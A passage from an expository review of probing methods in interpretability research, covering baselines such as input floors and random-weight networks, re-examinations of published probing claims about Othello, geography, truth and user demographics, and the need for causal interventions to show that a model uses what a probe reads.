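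The conditional gain would have been misleading here without a ceiling. With linear probes throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The ratio of gain to headroom stayed at 0.95.

This 0.95 is higher than the 0.78 in the table mainly because the ceiling was estimated with a linear model, which gave 0.63 under training conditions when the true value is 0.82. A ceiling estimate that is too low makes a network look better than it is, so studies should report how they estimated the ceiling.

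Garg also applied the method to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The floor was the R² achievable from sequencing depth, a measure of how thoroughly the instrument read each cell. On one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81 and the floor was 0.60, and on another they were 0.57 and 0.13. The raw difference is about twice as large on the second dataset (0.44 against 0.21), but the recovered shares are similar, at 0.52 and 0.57.

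### Four published claims

Garg then re-examined four influential studies of language and game models. Here the floor is the score of a classifier trained on simple features of the input, usually short sequences of characters or words, from the same training data as the probe. The scores in the table are R² for places and accuracy for everything else.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
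|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
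| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's level of education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of named places. Spelling alone predicts location well, but the 70-billion-parameter model recovers about three quarters of the remaining headroom for places worldwide and in the United States. The claim holds at those scales but isn't established for New York City, where place names often contain a borough or a number. There, the 70-billion-parameter model's score is within the floor's margin of error, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below the floor.

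In the board game Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves alone. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for the untrained network. The paper also reported that probes can read the board state from the network's activity.

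Garg's floor uses only who placed the last disc on each square and when, and ignores all flips. A linear probe for black, white or empty does worse than this floor, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the network tracks flips. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe scores 0.99, and adding the network's activity to the placement features raises accuracy by 18 points. With the colour labels, adding the activity doesn't raise accuracy. So the network does track flips, but a linear probe can read them only when discs are labelled relative to the current player. A nonlinear probe can partly recover the colours, reaching 0.89.

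Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent true and false statements along a linear direction. In a dataset of statements comparing two numbers, a text classifier can predict the truth from the wording alone with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so high accuracy from a probe trained and tested there is little evidence that the model represents truth. Testing on another topic is much more informative. Probes trained on number comparisons reached 97 per cent on Spanish–English translations, where the text classifier did no better than chance.

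Other transfers went badly. After training only on "larger than" statements, the text classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because its cues now indicated the wrong answer. The probes scored 7 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one. Garg doesn't calculate a share when the floor is this far below chance. The claim therefore holds for some transfers, but the evidence doesn't support a single truth direction for every kind of statement.

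**User demographics.** Chen, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity. A classifier given only the text does about as well on all four. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, which left plenty of clues in the text. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote them. The published accuracies therefore can't establish that the chatbot forms a picture of its user, though they don't rule it out. Because the text classifier leaves so little room for improvement, the shares in the table are too unstable to interpret.

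All the shares for these studies are approximate. Garg set the ceiling to 1. This is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board, but the true ceiling may be lower in the other cases, which would make their positive shares too low. A better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce the shares.

### Input floors and random-weight baselines

Unlike a random-weight baseline, a floor of this kind doesn't involve the network at all. Either can miss something that the other detects.

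Suppose a researcher uses a successful probe to claim that training taught a transformer to track each token's position. Testing this claim requires a random-weight baseline, because a probe could also read position from Chi and colleagues' untrained transformer. A floor based on the tokens' identities would not show this, since it would be at chance if their order were random. Similarly, the untrained Pythia-70M showed differences in wording that a comparison between paraphrases had not shown.

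A random-weight baseline can also be too low. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's linear probe scored 51 points higher at tagging parts of speech with pretrained GPT-2 than with a random version. Its score with the pretrained model, 89.6 per cent, is about what Zhang and Bowman got by choosing each word's most frequent tag. The two experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the margin arose because the random network made words hard to identify. An input floor would have shown how little evidence the probe's score provides about context.

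Recent studies often use several input baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared its probes for a text's authorship with classifiers based on characters, words and 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length. It also probed the average of the input embeddings, which can contain information learned in training. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on its test questions, requires a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions.

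### Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no available baseline can establish that a network represents linguistic structure. A probe might learn to label grammar using only the identities of the neighbouring words in the network's activity. They call this the context-only hypothesis.

Probes were trained to name a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. At BERT's best layers, they named the next word with 62.3 per cent accuracy and the previous one with 51.2 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent or less at the embedding layer. Accuracy fell to 24.2 per cent for words two places away and 14.7 per cent for words three places away.

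They then checked whether existing baselines rule the hypothesis out. Random labels and random word vectors test only memorisation, and ordinary word embeddings contain no information about a word's neighbours in a particular sentence. An untrained network that mixes in context is the strongest baseline they consider, but a trained network might beat it just by storing the neighbours in a more convenient form. We can't credit the trained network's margin to grammar without knowing everything else that training changed.

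Zhang and Bowman's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because probes did better on grammar with the trained networks even though they identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained ones. A more elaborate version is still possible, in which training gives similar neighbours similar vectors, so that a probe needs fewer examples to learn which combinations matter. Whether that counts as representing grammar depends on the definition, and Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that the field has not agreed on one.

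Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem. With up to 1,024 training examples, a probe named the relation between two words better from BERT's embedding layer than from a middle layer. The middle layer did better only with more examples. If it encoded grammatical relations directly, its advantage should have been clearest with few examples. They suggest that simple cues, such as the word "the", are easier to pick out before context has been mixed in.

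Even the number of inputs to the probe affects its score. ELMo's embedding layer has half as many dimensions as its first recurrent layer and did worse at every training size. With each embedding joined to a copy of itself, the embedding layer did better than the recurrent layer for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples. The copy added no information, so the improvement must have come from how the probe trains. A fair baseline should therefore have the same number of dimensions as the activity it is compared with.

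The objection is strong against the claim that a network represents grammar as linguists describe it, but much weaker against the claim that training made grammatical labels easier to predict. A comparison with a well-matched random network can support the second claim whatever features the probe uses. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept comparisons of this kind and recommend plotting accuracy across probe sizes and amounts of data.

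Some studies can also test a narrower explanation by removing the cues it depends on. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of sentences in which a mild word changes the moral meaning, such as lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone. A classifier based on single words could still reach 63 per cent. For the main test, Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shares almost none of the contrasting words. Successful transfer rules out the explanation that the probe memorised a list of words, but not every other shortcut.

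### When the network doesn't use what a probe can read

Even an excellent baseline only helps establish what a probe can read from a model. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with more readable grammar also handle grammar better. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One kind learns to place word vectors so that the distances between them match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, and its score is the share of the tree's links it recovers.

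They compared these scores with accuracy on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across the 32 models, the tree-distance probe's scores explained about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and none of the three probes' scores had a statistically significant relationship with that accuracy.

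Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "himself" with their antecedents showed a significant link. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about even this result, because a control probe trained on word meanings instead of syntax also predicted performance on one of the phenomena.

They also checked, sentence by sentence in four difficult sets, whether the probe recovered the link that seems necessary for the right answer, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40 to 60 per cent of sentences. Two unrelated events that each happen half the time would match in 50 per cent of cases.

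These results are good evidence against using probe accuracy as a substitute for testing grammar directly, but weaker evidence about how any one model works. All 32 models might rely on the structure that the probes detect but make mistakes for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change the models' internal activity to see whether their answers changed.

Belinkov describes a more direct demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activity. But Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it had a short description length. Ease of extraction, which description length measures, may therefore be a better guide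 than accuracy to whether a model uses a property, though the link is only a correlation.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who found the directions that a linear probe relies on, removed them from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

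Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show why such tests need controls. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into latents, then ranked the latents by their importance to a truth probe and by their effect on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing latents that ranked highly on both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

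A probe can also read a property in far more places than the network uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, scored 100 per cent at all 32 layers. An intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe's scores did not distinguish from the other layers.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

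A claim about one component needs a comparison in which only that component changes. Resetting a trained layer provides such a comparison, but it tests whether the network relies on the layer. Testing what a matrix stores requires a fixed readout.

| Claim | Comparison it requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoded:** a probe can read the property from the activity | The probe's held-out score against a floor from simple inputs, with a control task for memorisation and, if possible, test examples without the usual cues | Whether training is responsible |
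| **Learned:** training made the property easier to read | The same type of probe on the trained network and on several random networks with the same architecture | Whether the network represents the property itself or features that help predict it |
| **Stored in this component:** the component's weights hold the associations | The same fixed readout on the learned weights and on random ones, with input and output vectors that were not fitted to the answers | Whether the rest of the network can retrieve them |
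| **Used:** the information affects the network's output | The output before and after removing or changing the information, against an equally large random change | Whether other parts of the network normally do the same job |
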